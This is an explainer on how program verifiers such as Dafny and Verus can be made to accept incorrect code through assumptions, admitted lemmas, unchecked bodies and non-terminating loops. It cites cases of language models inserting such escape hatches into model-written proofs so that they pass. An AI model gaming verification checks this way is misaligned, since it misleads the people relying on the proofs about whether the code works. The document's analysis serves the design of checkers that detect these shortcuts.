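# Escape hatches in program verifiers and AI-generated verified code

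## What a program verifier checks and what it takes on trust

A program verifier is a tool that tries to prove that a program meets its specification for every allowed input. The specification is a formal statement of what the program must do. A verifier reasons about the code instead of running it on chosen inputs, as testing does, so a successful proof also covers inputs that nobody thought to try. Until recently, such proofs took experts years of work by hand. In autumn 2026, Metz reported in the New York Times that startups, and laboratories such as Anthropic and OpenAI, were building AI systems meant to do the same work in hours or days. Whether a person or an AI writes the code, a proof is only as good as the specification and the facts that the verifier accepted without proof. An escape hatch is any construct or change that lets code pass verification without doing what it was intended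 to do.

The method below is in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. It is meant to return the largest element of an array of non-negative integers (the type `nat`), but it returns 0 for every array.

```dafny
method Max(a: array<nat>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures 0 <= m
{
  m := 0;
}
```

Dafny accepts it because the `ensures` line requires only that the result is not negative, which is true of both the largest element and 0. The example follows one in Dafny's tutorial, where a method for absolute values is required only to return a non-negative result, and a body that always returns 0 satisfies that requirement.

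### From code to proof obligations

A specification consists of preconditions (keyword `requires`), which must hold when a function is called, postconditions (`ensures`), which the function guarantees when it returns, and the definitions that both use. A function's preconditions and postconditions form its contract. The verifier derives proof obligations from the code and the contract. These are logical statements that it must prove before it accepts the program. Many of them come from the code alone. According to Dafny's reference manual, the verifier must prove that every divisor is nonzero, every array index is within bounds, and every recursive function terminates.

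A verifier turns an assignment into logic by substitution. If a condition F must hold after `x := Y`, then F with x replaced by Y must hold before it. In the program above, `0 <= m` after `m := 0` becomes `0 <= 0`, which is true, so the proof is complete. A branch adds its condition to what must be proved. The manual gives the example of a method that must return at least 2 but returns 1 whenever its input `b` is true. Working back to the start of the method and simplifying leaves the requirement that `b` is false, which does not hold for every input.

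A verifier passes most of its proof obligations to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. The formula may involve integers, arrays and other data. To prove a statement, the verifier has the solver search for values that make the statement false. In Verus, a verifier for Rust, the solver looks for argument values that satisfy the precondition but make the postcondition fail (Jain, Barke and colleagues, *What's in a Proof?*, 2025). If the solver reports that there are none, the proof is done. If it reports that there are some, either the code has a bug or the solver needs more hints. Dafny does the same using Boogie, an intermediate verification language, and a solver called Z3.

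The solver may also stop without an answer. Z3 searches with incomplete heuristics and some randomness, so it can miss a proof that exists, and the manual warns that a small, valid edit may make a working proof time out. The verifier may therefore reject correct code, but when it accepts a program, the solver has found a proof of every obligation it received.

### The running example

For arrays of arbitrary integers, a correct `Max` looks like this:

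```dafny
method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && a[k] == m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
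    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The precondition excludes the empty array, which has no largest element. The `forall` postcondition guarantees that every element is at most `m`. The arrow `==>` means "implies", so this clause applies only to valid indices. The `exists` postcondition guarantees that some element equals `m`. Both postconditions are needed, because a body that returned the maximum plus one would satisfy the `forall` clause, and a body that returned `a[0]` would satisfy the `exists` clause.

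The loop may run any number of times, so the verifier cannot check each iteration separately. The programmer therefore supplies a loop invariant, a statement that holds each time execution reaches the loop test. The invariant here has three clauses. One states that `i` stays in range, and the other two restate the postconditions for the first `i` elements of the array, which the loop has already examined.

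On entry, `i` is 1 and `m` is `a[0]`. The precondition implies `1 <= 1 <= a.Length`. The only index below 1 is 0, so the other clauses reduce to `a[0] <= a[0]` and `a[0] == a[0]`.

Dafny verifies the loop by mathematical induction on the number of iterations. For the inductive step, it assumes the invariant and the loop test `i < a.Length` at the top of the body, for arbitrary values of `i` and `m`, and must prove the invariant again at the bottom, where `i` is larger by one. If `a[i] > m`, then the new `m` is `a[i]`, which is larger than all earlier elements and equals the element at index `i`. If `a[i] <= m`, then `m` keeps its value, which is at least as large as the new element and still equals one of the earlier ones.

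When the loop exits, its test has failed, so `i >= a.Length`. The invariant gives `i <= a.Length`, so `i == a.Length`. Substituting `a.Length` for `i` turns the last two clauses of the invariant into the two postconditions.

Dafny must also check the array accesses and termination. The precondition makes `a[0]` safe, and the loop test and the lower bound on `i` make `a[i]` safe. To prove termination, Dafny needs a quantity that decreases at every iteration and cannot fall below zero. In a loop like this one, it guesses `a.Length - i` without help. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts proof obligations into five categories: postconditions, preconditions at call sites, safety, loop invariants and termination. `Max` calls nothing, so it creates obligations in every category except preconditions at call sites.

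Without the `exists` line in the invariant, Dafny rejects the program, even though the program still returns the right answer on every input. After a loop, the verifier can reason about the variables that the loop changed using only the invariant and the fact that the loop condition is false. An invariant is a proof annotation, which means that it helps the verifier but has no effect when the program runs. Assertions and calls to lemmas are also proof annotations. An assertion states an intermediate fact for the solver to prove, and a lemma is a separately stated fact with its own proof.

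### Contracts and modular checking

Dafny and Verus verify one function at a time. When Dafny checks `Max`, it assumes the precondition and must prove the postconditions. When it checks a method that calls `Max`, it must prove the precondition at the call and may then assume the postconditions, without using the body of `Max`.

If a caller passes an array holding 4, 9 and 2, the full contract implies that the result is 9, because no element exceeds the result and some element equals it. The contract of the program that returns 0 implies only that the result is not negative. Under that contract, an assertion that the result is 9 would fail even if the body were the correct loop. Similarly, Dafny cannot prove that the tutorial's absolute-value method returns 3 for an input of 3 when the method has a correct body but only the non-negative postcondition. *Preconditions (requires clauses)*, a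 chapter of the Verus guide, gives a similar example with a function that multiplies by eight. Verus cannot prove that the function turns 10 into 80 until the programmer adds a postcondition relating output to input.

This arrangement keeps each proof small, so verification runs at a tolerable speed. It also means that the verifier checks a caller in the same way whether the contract the caller relies on has been proved or only assumed.

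Dafny treats functions differently from methods. A function's body is a single expression that the verifier can expand, and specifications may use the function. One could shorten the postconditions of `Max` to `m == largest(a)` and define `largest` elsewhere. The contract's meaning would then depend on that definition. If somebody defined `largest` as 0, the program that returns 0 would verify again, even though the postcondition looks correct.

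### Ghost code

Contracts, invariants and assertions are ghost code, which exists only for the proof. Programmers can also declare ghost variables and ghost functions. Verus' *Specification code, proof code, executable code* divides programs into three modes: `spec` code describes properties, `proof` code proves them, and `exec` code is ordinary Rust that compiles and runs. The compiler erases `spec` and `proof` code, so proofs add no run-time overhead.

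The compiler removes assumptions, so if a programmer tells the verifier to assume that an array is sorted and it is not, the compiled program does not check for the mistake. Dafny has a separate statement, `expect`, that adds a check. The verifier assumes its condition is true, and the compiler inserts a run-time test that halts the program if the condition is false.

### Four verifiers

The four verifiers most relevant here implement these ideas differently. Dafny is its own language, with a compiler that translates verified programs into C#, Java, Go and several other languages. Verus verifies Rust code. Lattuada, Hance and colleagues (2023) designed it so that programmers also write specifications and proofs in Rust, and Rust's ownership and borrowing checks apply to the proofs as well as the code. In F\*, a functional language, the specification is written mainly in the types. The return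 type of `Max` would be something like "an integer m that is an element of a and at least as large as all the others", and code and proof are harder to separate. SPARK is a subset of Ada that uses Ada's own syntax for preconditions and postconditions, so the same contract can be used in a proof or compiled into a run-time check.

### What remains on trust

With any of the four, a successful verification leaves these things to trust:

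- The specification. The verifier compares code with contract and has no access to what the author wanted. `0 <= m` was a true statement about maxima and a useless one.
- The stated assumptions. These are facts that the program tells the verifier to accept, including lemmas without a proof.
- The unchecked code. The verifier may use the contract of a function without examining its body, and a verified program may link to libraries in other languages. In Dafny's case only the code that originates in Dafny has been through the verifier.
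- The tool itself, meaning the translation into logic, the solver, the compiler and the run-time library. The manual suggests placing an `assert` and then an `expect` with the same condition at one point in a program. If the proof succeeds and the run-time test fails, the compiler has a bug.

Testing can check some of what a verifier takes on trust. The HAMR toolchain generates Verus contracts from system models. Its documentation, *How GUMBO Contracts are Translated to Verus Contracts to Support Formal Verification*, describes using Verus to prove the code against the contract and leaving the contract, the trusted base and everything outside the model to testing.

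Program verifiers offer bypass constructs, which are language features such as `assume`, `admit` and `external_body` that tell the verifier to accept something without proof. They exist mostly for practical reasons, since proofs take time and people need to work on one part while another is unfinished. Jain and colleagues recorded eight experts at Microsoft Research, six of them maintainers or designers of the language they used, as they solved proof tasks. The F\* users tended to postpone parts of a proof with `admit` or `assume`, while the Verus users more often commented out code to concentrate on one piece. Assumptions also help users diagnose a failed proof. If the proof succeeds once they assume a certain fact, they know that fact was missing. Verus's guide sets the convention that a finished proof should contain none of these assumptions.

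Other uses are permanent. A program that prints to a screen or reads a file depends on an operating system that nobody has modelled in the verifier's logic, and the guide's example leaves a printing function unverified for that reason. Similarly, a Dafny program can call a random-number generator written in another language, but Dafny has no body to check against the contract. There are also mathematical facts that the solver cannot prove on its own. No procedure can decide every statement about integer multiplication, for instance. A programmer can often help the solver by writing a lemma and proving it by hand, or can state the fact as an axiom if the proof is too laborious. Banning all bypass constructs would therefore exclude a good deal of legitimate software, so a checker has to distinguish a deliberate axiom from a shortcut added to silence an error.

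### Given and model-written specifications

How much this matters for code written by a language model depends on who writes the specification. When the task supplies the specification, the model must return it unchanged. For `Max`, the model would receive the signature, the `requires` line and both `ensures` lines, and would write the loop and its invariant. Ma and colleagues train models on two versions of this task, one where the model writes both the code and the proof annotations, and one where it adds only the annotations to existing code. Their Dafny programs come from DafnyBench, a collection of human-written verified programs whose median specification has one precondition and two postconditions, the same as `Max`. Their other benchmark, SWE-Proof, models real changes to Python projects, and its specifications have a median length of 117 lines.

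In a task with a model-written specification, the model writes the contract itself from an informal request, such as "write a verified function that returns the largest element of an array". It could answer with the program that returns 0, and Dafny would accept it. If the specification of `Max` were given, the model would have to alter the contract or bypass the proof to submit that program, and a checking program can detect many such changes by comparing the submission with the original file. When the model writes the specification, there is no original contract to compare against, only the English request.

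## Assumptions and admitted lemmas

Dafny, Verus, F\* and SPARK each have a statement that adds a fact to a proof without proving it. In Dafny and Verus, this statement is `assume`. It is written like an assertion, but it removes proof obligations instead of adding one.

### How an assumption changes the proof

A verifier can work backwards from the postcondition. For each statement it computes a weakest precondition, which is the least demanding condition that must hold before the statement so that a goal Q holds after it. For an assignment, this is the substitution described earlier. For assertions and assumptions the rules are:

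```
wp(assert P, Q)  =  P && Q
wp(assume P, Q)  =  P ==> Q
```

If Q must hold after `assert P`, the verifier must prove both P and Q before it. For `assume P`, it must prove only that Q holds if P does. The verifier also assumes the condition of an `if` statement, such as `a[i] > m`, inside the branch where it holds. The compiled program tests that condition before entering the branch, but nothing tests the condition in an `assume`.

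An implication is true whenever its left side is false. `assume false` therefore makes every later obligation on the same path true. This `Max` has the full contract and returns 0:

```dafny
method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m
{
  m := 0;
  assume false;
}
```

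Let Q stand for the two postconditions together. `false ==> Q` simplifies to `true`, and substituting 0 for `m` in `true` changes nothing, so Dafny only has to prove that `a.Length > 0` implies `true`. It verifies the method and gives a warning about the assumption. Without the `assume` line, it would have to prove that every element is at most 0 and that some element equals 0, which is false for an array holding 4, 9 and 2.

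A less conspicuous version assumes the two postconditions themselves. The obligation is then `Q ==> Q`, which is also true. An assumption in effect restricts the proof to the executions in which it holds. No executions remain after `assume false`, so Dafny would accept even `assert 1 == 2` on the next line. Dafny would still reject that assertion after the copied postconditions, because some executions satisfy them, such as one where `m` is 0 and the array contains 0 and -5. A test for contradictions can therefore catch `assume false` and miss the copied postconditions.

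Dafny still checks obligations that arise before the assumption. If the body began with `m := a[a.Length]`, Dafny would reject it even with `assume false` on the next line, because the index is out of range. Moving `assume false` to the top of the body would remove the error. An assumption in one branch of an `if` does not affect the obligations in the other branch.

Loops are less obvious. Here is another body for `Max`:

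```dafny
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && a[k] == m
  {
    i := i + 1;
    assume false;
  }
```

This code always returns the first element, yet Dafny accepts both postconditions because the loop body ends with `assume false`. The invariant holds on entry, but the check that the loop body preserves it comes after `assume false` and so passes trivially. Dafny then uses the invariant after the loop as though preservation had been proved.

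A loop that never ends can have the same effect without the keyword. After a loop, the verifier can assume that the loop condition is false, so if the condition is `true`, it can assume `false`. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling Up* (Di et al., 2026) describes language models fine-tuned to write Verus proofs and includes an example of such a loop from one model's output. The function, `rolling_max`, should return the running maximum of a list. The model's version computes the result but, just before returning it, enters an endless loop that only asserts `true`. Verus accepted the function's postconditions even though the function never returns. Verus has since started requiring a `decreases` clause on every loop, which names a quantity that shrinks with each iteration. Dafny skips the termination check only for a loop marked `decreases *`, and the enclosing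 method's specification must include the same mark.

Dafny also assumes an assertion after failing to prove it. If `assert false` replaced `assume false` in the `Max` that returns 0, Dafny would report one error, at the assertion, and none for the postconditions. The number of errors is therefore a poor guide to how much of a proof is missing.

### The constructs in each tool

| Tool | Construct | What passes without proof |
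|---|---|---|
| Dafny | `assume P;` | P, for the rest of the path |
| Dafny | lemma without a body | its postcondition, at every call |
| Dafny | loop without a body | that the loop preserves its invariant and terminates |
| Verus | `assume(P)` | P, for the rest of the path |
| Verus | `admit()` | everything on the rest of the path |
| Verus | `axiom fn`, or a `proof fn` with `external_body` | its postcondition, at every call |
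| F\* | `assume`, `admit ()` | the same as in Verus |
| F\* | `--admit_smt_queries true` | every obligation that would go to the solver while the option is on |
| SPARK | `pragma Assume (P);` | P, for the rest of the path |
| SPARK | `pragma Annotate` on a check | the check that it names |

Dafny warns about every `assume` statement unless it is marked `{:axiom}`, which means that the programmer takes responsibility for the assumed fact. A language model can also write the attribute, so its presence shows only that a person or a model chose to suppress the warning.

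Dafny's verifier accepts a lemma without a body. The compiler flags it, even though lemmas produce no code, unless the lemma is marked `{:axiom}`. Similarly, if the loop body is deleted from the correct `Max`, braces included, the method still verifies, because the invariant holds on entry and implies the postconditions on exit, and there is no iteration to check. Only compiling the method produces an error, so an evaluation that runs only the verifier would not detect the missing body.

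The *Statements* chapter of the Dafny manual describes another form of assumption that is easy to overlook. The statement `y :| P` assigns `y` some value that satisfies `P`, and Dafny normally requires a proof that such a value exists. Writing `y :| assume P` removes this requirement. If the `Max` that returns 0 ended with `expect` statements for its two postconditions, it would verify, but the run-time checks would halt it on the array 4, 9, 2 before it returned a wrong answer.

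The Verus guide's chapter *Assumptions and trusted components* lists `assume` statements and axioms, which are proof functions marked `external_body`. Using the same attribute on executable code raises separate problems because it makes Verus trust the function's contract, as `{:verify false}` can in Dafny. In *Tunable Automation*, Bai, Hawblitzel and Lattuada (2025) write Verus library axioms as `axiom fn` declarations with no body. One states that the length of two joined sequences is the sum of their lengths.

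Di and colleagues count `assume`, `admit`, `external_body`, `axiom` and `assert(false)` as assumptions. The verifier must still prove `assert(false)`, which it can do only where the facts on the path contradict each other. Someone may have introduced that contradiction deliberately, but ordinary proofs by contradiction also end in one. A checker that rejected every added `assert(false)` would therefore reject some valid proofs, such as one by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the Verus guide that uses it several times, each time after deriving an impossible case.

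In F\*, `assume` adds one fact, and `admit ()` accepts whatever remains to be proved without proof. With the option `--admit_smt_queries true`, F\* accepts every solver query as if it had succeeded, though it still performs the type checking that needs no solver. A programmer can switch this option on for a single definition in the middle of a file, so a reader has to check between definitions as well as inside them.

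SPARK treats assumptions differently because its assertions can also be checked at run time. According to *Assertion Pragmas*, by SPARK's developer, AdaCore, every assertion pragma raises an exception when its condition is false, if the program was compiled with assertions enabled. *Pragma Assume*, in the manual for GCC's Ada compiler, reserves `pragma Assume` for facts about the outside environment, for example that an integer type has at least 64 bits on the target machine. Such a fact cannot be proved from the program, and the run-time check guards against a wrong guess. GNATprove, the SPARK verifier, can also warn about a `pragma Assume` whose condition is always false, as AdaCore's *How to Use GNATprove in a Team* notes. A programmer can justify an individual check that GNATprove failed to prove by adding an annotation that identifies the message, classifies it as a false positive or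 as intentional, and gives a reason in words, which GNATprove does not examine.

### An assumption in a model's proof

Di and colleagues print another model-written proof, for a function that should return true exactly when every element of a list lies below a threshold `t`:

```rust
fn below_threshold(l: &[i32], t: i32) -> (result: bool)
    ensures
        result == forall|i: int| 0 <= i < l.len() ==> l[i] < t,
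{
    for i in 0..l.len()
    {
        if l[i] >= t {
            return false;
        }
    }
    assume(forall|i: int| 0 <= i < l.len() ==> l[i] < t);
    true
}
```

The function has two exits. `return false` comes before the assumption, so Verus has to prove that result correct, and it can because the test has just found an element that is not below `t`. At the other exit, Verus must prove that all elements are below `t`, but the loop has no invariant, so Verus has no information about the elements the loop examined. The assumption states exactly what Verus must prove there.

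The executable code is correct, and the assumed fact is true. The proof lacks only one line at the head of the loop, `invariant forall|j: int| 0 <= j < i ==> l[j] < t`. But the assumption would also hide a bug. If the test were `l[i] > t`, the function would return true for a list containing 5 and a threshold of 5, and Verus would still accept it. Anyone who wants to know whether the function is correct therefore has to read the loop, which verification was supposed to make unnecessary.

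The Verus guide's chapter *Using assert and assume to develop proofs* teaches programmers to put a temporary assumption at the end of an unfinished proof. Its example is a lemma that the intersection of two finite sets has no more elements than the first set. Verus cannot prove the postcondition, so the programmer assumes it at the end of the lemma, and Verus reports one function verified and no errors. The programmer then copies the assumption into both branches of the proof and changes one copy to an assertion, and that branch fails. Over the next few rounds, the programmer replaces the assumption with smaller ones until the missing fact is that intersecting an empty set with another set gives the empty set. Verus can prove this after a hint to compare the sets element by element. The other branch needs a similar hint that removing an element before the intersection gives the same set as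 removing it afterward. The final proof contains no assumptions.

Verus reports success at both the start and the end of this process, so a model that stops after the first step still has a file that passes. The `below_threshold` listing looks like such a file, but it doesn't show whether the model tried to prove the fact and failed or never tried.

### When the false statement is a lemma

An assumption inside `Max` affects the proof of `Max` but not the proofs of its callers, which use only the contract. If a caller passes 4, 9 and 2 to the `Max` with `assume false`, the verifier can prove that the result is 9, but the running program returns 0. The verifier still cannot prove in the caller that 1 equals 2, because a correct body could meet the contract of `Max`. Replacing the body with the correct loop fixes the error without any change to the callers' proofs.

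An admitted lemma has no body that could be repaired in this way. Callers rely on its statement, and if the statement is false, the falsehood enters their proofs directly. Consider a lemma that every array has a largest element:

```dafny
lemma {:axiom} HasMaximum(a: array<int>)
  ensures exists i :: 0 <= i < a.Length &&
          forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= a[i]
```

It sounds right in English, and it is right for every array except the empty one. For an array of length 0, the lemma promises an index `i` with `0 <= i < 0`. No such integer exists, so the postcondition is equivalent to `false`, and calling the lemma on an empty array has the same effect as `assume false`. The caller does not even need to receive an empty array, since it can create one:

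```dafny
{
  m := 0;
  var empty := new int[0];
  HasMaximum(empty);
}
```

With this body, `Max` verifies against its full contract and returns 0. The body calls `HasMaximum`, a lemma with a plausible name that may be in another file. It contains no `assume` or attribute, and the specification is unchanged. Any other method that can call `HasMaximum` can use it to prove anything, including properties unrelated to arrays.

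Adding `requires a.Length > 0` to the lemma makes it true. The call on `empty` then fails to verify because Dafny cannot prove the precondition. Dafny lemmas may contain loops, so the repaired lemma can be proved with a version of the loop in `Max` that tracks the index of the largest element. Trying to write that proof for the original lemma would have exposed the mistake, because the loop needs a first element to start from, but a programmer who admits the lemma skips this check.

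How far a false statement spreads also depends on whether callers have to invoke it explicitly. Dafny uses a lemma's postcondition only where the code calls the lemma, but the postconditions of a function without a body are available wherever an expression mentions the function. Verus's `broadcast` feature can make a lemma's statement available to the solver across many proofs without separate calls. The last two mechanisms save a good deal of typing, but if a fact is false, they can let unrelated proofs succeed because of it, and a programmer reading one of those proofs may see no reference to it.

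### A legitimate axiom and how to check it

Some axioms belong in a development. Bakšys, Zetzsche and Bouissou (2025), in *miniF2F-Dafny*, translated a benchmark of 488 competition and course problems in mathematics into Dafny. Dafny has no built-in sum over a set, so they supplied one, which is equivalent to this:

```dafny
function {:axiom} sum<T>(s: set<T>, f: T -> real): real
  ensures s == {} ==> sum(s, f) == 0.0
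  ensures forall x :: x in s ==> sum(s, f) == f(x) + sum(s - {x}, f)
```

The sum over the empty set is 0. For a nonempty set, the sum is `f(x)` plus the sum over the remaining elements, whichever element `x` is removed. The function has no body, so Dafny accepts both clauses without proof.

This axiom and the assumption in `below_threshold` are both true and unproved. But the assumption is about its function's own input and states what the function was supposed to prove. The axiom describes a general mathematical operation and was written before any model attempted a problem, so a reader can judge it without reading any solutions.

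To accept the axiom, the reader must be satisfied that some function meets both clauses for every input. The risk lies in the words "any element", because the second clause gives one equation for each `x` in the set, and all of them must produce the same number. They do, because a Dafny `set` is finite and real numbers add up to the same total in any order. Suppose the clause instead read `f(x) - sum(s - {x}, f)`, with `f` returning each number unchanged. For the set containing 1 and 2, taking out 1 first would give 1 - 2 = -1, and taking out 2 first would give 2 - 1 = 1. The axiom would then imply that -1 equals 1, and no proof that used it could be trusted.

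The reader should also check whether the clauses describe the intended function and no other. These clauses do, because the first gives the value for the empty set and the second determines the value for a set of n elements from the values for sets of n - 1 elements.

The paper's axiom for the logarithm, `log(x)`, fails the first of these checks. As printed, it has no precondition, and its three postconditions make the result positive exactly when `x > 1`, negative exactly when `0 < x < 1`, and zero exactly when `x == 1`. If `x` is -1, none of these conditions holds, so the result can't be positive, negative, or zero, which is impossible for a real number. A proof that mentions `log(-1.0)` can therefore derive `false`, just as a call to `HasMaximum` on an empty array can. Adding the precondition `x > 0.0` would remove the contradiction.

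The axiom for `logb(b, x)`, the logarithm of `x` to base `b`, contradicts itself even for ordinary arguments. One clause makes the result positive whenever `x > 1`. Another makes it equal to `log(x) / log(b)` for positive `x` and any positive `b` other than 1. If `b` is 0.5 and `x` is 2, the first clause makes the result positive and the second makes it negative.

Besides these definitions, Bakšys and colleagues admitted 108 lemmas on topics such as trigonometry and complex numbers, because they wanted the benchmark to test whether models could find proofs from known facts. Before including the lemmas, they compared them with theorems in Mathlib, a large library of machine-checked mathematics. They write that they are "cautiously confident" about the definitions, but note the usual risks of axioms. Their validator rejects any model solution that contains `assume` or the `:axiom` attribute,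 and permits axioms only in the two library files. This stops a model from adding a false axiom, but it would not stop a solution from using the contradiction in `log`, because a proof can mention `log(-1.0)` without containing either forbidden word.

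## External functions and bodies the verifier does not check

A verifier can trust executable code in the same way as an admitted lemma, by accepting a function's contract and skipping its body. In Dafny, the attribute `{:verify false}` does this:

```dafny
method {:verify false} Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m
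{
  m := 0;
}

method Gap(a: array<int>) returns (g: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures g >= 0
{
  var m := Max(a);
  g := m - a[0];
}
```

`Gap` returns how far the first element lies below the largest. It has no attribute, so Dafny checks it in full. At `k == 0`, the `forall` postcondition of `Max` gives `a[0] <= m`, so `m - a[0]` cannot be negative. Each step of the proof is valid, but the proof relies on the contract of `Max`, which is false.

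When the compiled program runs on [5, 3, 7], `Max` returns 0 and `Gap` returns -5 instead of 2. The program keeps running because the compiler has removed the contracts. Since Dafny had proved `g >= 0`, it would also have accepted a later statement that allocates an array of length `g`, and that statement would fail at run time. The failure would appear in verified code, possibly several calls away from the attribute that caused it.

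For callers, `{:verify false}` has the same effect as ending `Max` with `assume false`. But it also removes the checks inside the body, so Dafny would accept `m := a[a.Length]` as the body's first line.

### What each construct skips

| Tool | Construct | What the verifier still checks | What runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | `{:verify false}` | nothing in the method | the Dafny body |
| Dafny | `{:axiom}` on a method | that contract and body are well-formed | the Dafny body |
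| Dafny | `{:extern}` | that the contract is well-formed | code in the target language |
| Verus | `external_body` | that the contract is well-formed | the Rust body |
| Verus | `assume_specification` | that the contract is well-formed | an existing library function |
| F\* | `assume val` | that the type is well-formed | handwritten code, for example in OCaml or C |
| SPARK | body with `SPARK_Mode => Off` | the contract | the Ada body |

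Dafny's manual discourages `{:verify false}` and recommends `{:axiom}`, which removes only the check that the body meets its postconditions. With `{:axiom}`, Dafny should still report the out-of-range index, but it would accept the body that returns 0. A third attribute, `{:only}`, turns off verification for every other function and method in the file. Programmers use it to focus on one proof, and Dafny always warns about it. If somebody put `{:only}` on an empty method in the same file as `Max`, Dafny would accept any body for `Max` with that warning.

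The `{:extern}` attribute connects a Dafny declaration to code in the language that Dafny compiles to. The declaration may include a Dafny body for use in reasoning, but the compiler discards that body, so a correct loop inside an external `Max` does not show that the C# function being run is correct. The attribute can also give the name of the external function, which Dafny does not check. The C# compiler will report a misspelled name, but no tool will detect a name that refers to the wrong function with the same argument and result types, such as one that returns the smallest element. Dafny's data types also differ from those of the target language, so programmers usually write a small conversion function by hand, which becomes part of the trusted code.

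In Verus, the `external_body` attribute marks a function whose body the verifier does not check. Verus's *Calling unverified code from verified code* applies it to a function that computes Fibonacci numbers with a loop. The loop is correct but has no invariant, so Verus would reject it without the attribute. With the attribute, Verus would also accept an incorrect loop. Verus's guide to proof-writing with language models lists adding `external_body` among the typical ways models cheat.

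In Verus, a programmer can use `assume_specification` to give a contract to a function in Rust's standard library. The Verus guide's example is `std::mem::swap`, with the assumed postcondition that the two values are swapped. Verus's library, `vstd`, supplies many such contracts, and Verus rejects a second contract for the same function.

The `external` attribute hides an item from Verus altogether. Calling a hidden function from a verified function causes an error, so the attribute adds no assumption about the hidden function. In practice, according to Verus, developers call the hidden function from an `external_body` function, whose contract then covers both. Hidden implementations of traits (sets of operations that a Rust type must provide) need more care. Verus leaves some trait checks to the Rust compiler, and a hidden implementation can change which programs the compiler accepts.

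A contract on an external trait covers more code than any other assumption in Verus. In the guide's example, a trait's function `f` must return a number above 7. Verified code can then rely on that bound for every type that implements the trait, including types not yet written in unverified libraries. A library author who doesn't know about Verus could invalidate the proof by writing an `f` that returns 3.

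F\* and SPARK also let programmers declare functions whose implementations the verifier does not check. In F\*, `assume val` declares a name and its type without a definition, and the programmer supplies the implementation in the language F\* translates to. Since F\* types can contain the whole specification, an assumed `Max` could have a return type that specifies the largest element while its OCaml implementation returns 0. In SPARK, a package can keep its declarations in SPARK and switch `SPARK_Mode` off for the body, perhaps because the body uses Ada features outside the subset. GNATprove then relies on the contract when it checks callers. It also assumes properties that its other analyses would normally establish, for example that a function has no side effects, so the programmer must ensure these by hand.

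### The unwritten part of a contract

A contract also limits what a function may change. In Dafny, a `modifies` clause lists the objects that a method may alter, and without one, callers may assume that the method does not change existing objects. `Max` has no `modifies` clause. Suppose an external implementation finds the maximum by sorting the array in place and returning the last element. On [5, 3, 7] it correctly returns 7, and a test of the two postconditions would pass. But the array is now [3, 5, 7], so `Gap` subtracts 3 and returns 4 instead of 2. This mistake is harder to make in Verus, because a Rust function that receives a shared reference to a vector of integers cannot reorder it without `unsafe` code.

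An omission can also make the contract contradict itself. *Modeling External State Correctly*, a page from Dafny's wiki, specifies an external dictionary with an operation `Put` that adds an entry. The contract for `Put` includes `modifies this` and a postcondition that the new contents equal the old contents plus the entry. Without `modifies this`, the verifier would assume in the caller that `Put` leaves the dictionary unchanged. After a call that adds an entry to an empty dictionary, the contents would have to be both empty and non-empty, and the verifier could prove anything. An external `Max` without its precondition has the same defect, because its postcondition requires the result to be an element of the array even when the array is empty.

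To catch such contradictions, the wiki page suggests writing a dummy implementation in Dafny and verifying it against the contract. The dummy can be slow and doesn't have to run in the finished program. If it verifies without assumptions of its own, the contract can at least be satisfied. This check would expose a missing `modifies` clause on `Put`, but not an external `Max` that returns 0, because that error is in the external code rather than the contract.

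### Functions that never return

A postcondition applies only when a function returns, so Verus accepted the endless loop in `rolling_max`. Proofs of termination rule out such loops, but verifiers allow exemptions because some programs, such as servers, are supposed to run indefinitely.

In Dafny, `decreases *` exempts a method from the termination check, and any method that calls it must also declare `decreases *`. If `Max` had this clause, its caller `Gap` would need it too, and a reader would see from `Gap`'s contract that it might not return.

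Verus behaves differently. According to Verus' *Attributes*, `exec_allows_no_decreases_clause` removes the requirement for a termination measure from a function, a module or a whole crate (a Rust package). Verus also does not check that the functions a function calls terminate. The endless loop from `rolling_max` could therefore move into a helper:

```rust
#[verifier::exec_allows_no_decreases_clause]
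fn spin()
    ensures false,
{
    loop {}
}
```

The postcondition `false` is acceptable because `spin` never returns. If `max` calls `spin()` and then returns 0, Verus may assume `false` after the call and accept both postconditions. `max` contains no loop or recursion, so it needs neither a termination measure nor an attribute.

This version of `max` hangs on [5, 3, 7]. Unlike the trusted body that returns 0, it never returns a wrong maximum, and one test with a time limit would reveal the hang. The Verus exemption applies only to executable functions because the compiler erases proof code. If a proof that never terminates could establish `false`, the compiled program would keep running and rely on a false fact.

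### Why programs need trusted code

Besides files and other operating-system services, programs depend on clocks, hardware and cryptographic libraries that the verifier cannot examine. A clock returns a different value each time the program reads it, and a hardware register can change without any assignment in the code. Cryptographic libraries often contain hand-tuned assembly that has been in use for years, and a verified replacement might be slower or take years to write.

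The evidence on how often assumptions about outside code fail comes mainly from systems that researchers wrote by hand. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, written in Dafny, and Verdi and Chapar, written in the proof assistant Coq. Distributed systems run on several computers that exchange messages, so they depend heavily on networks and disks. The researchers reviewed the code, tested the running systems and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers while others gave clients wrong results.

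Eleven of the 16 bugs, or 69 percent, were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system. Three were in specifications and two in the verification tools. The researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols themselves, which are notoriously hard to get right in distributed systems. They studied only three research prototypes and may have missed some bugs, so 69 percent is not a reliable estimate of the general rate. Still, most of the bugs they found were in a small part of the trusted code. They built a testing toolkit for that part, which could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

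### Limiting the risk

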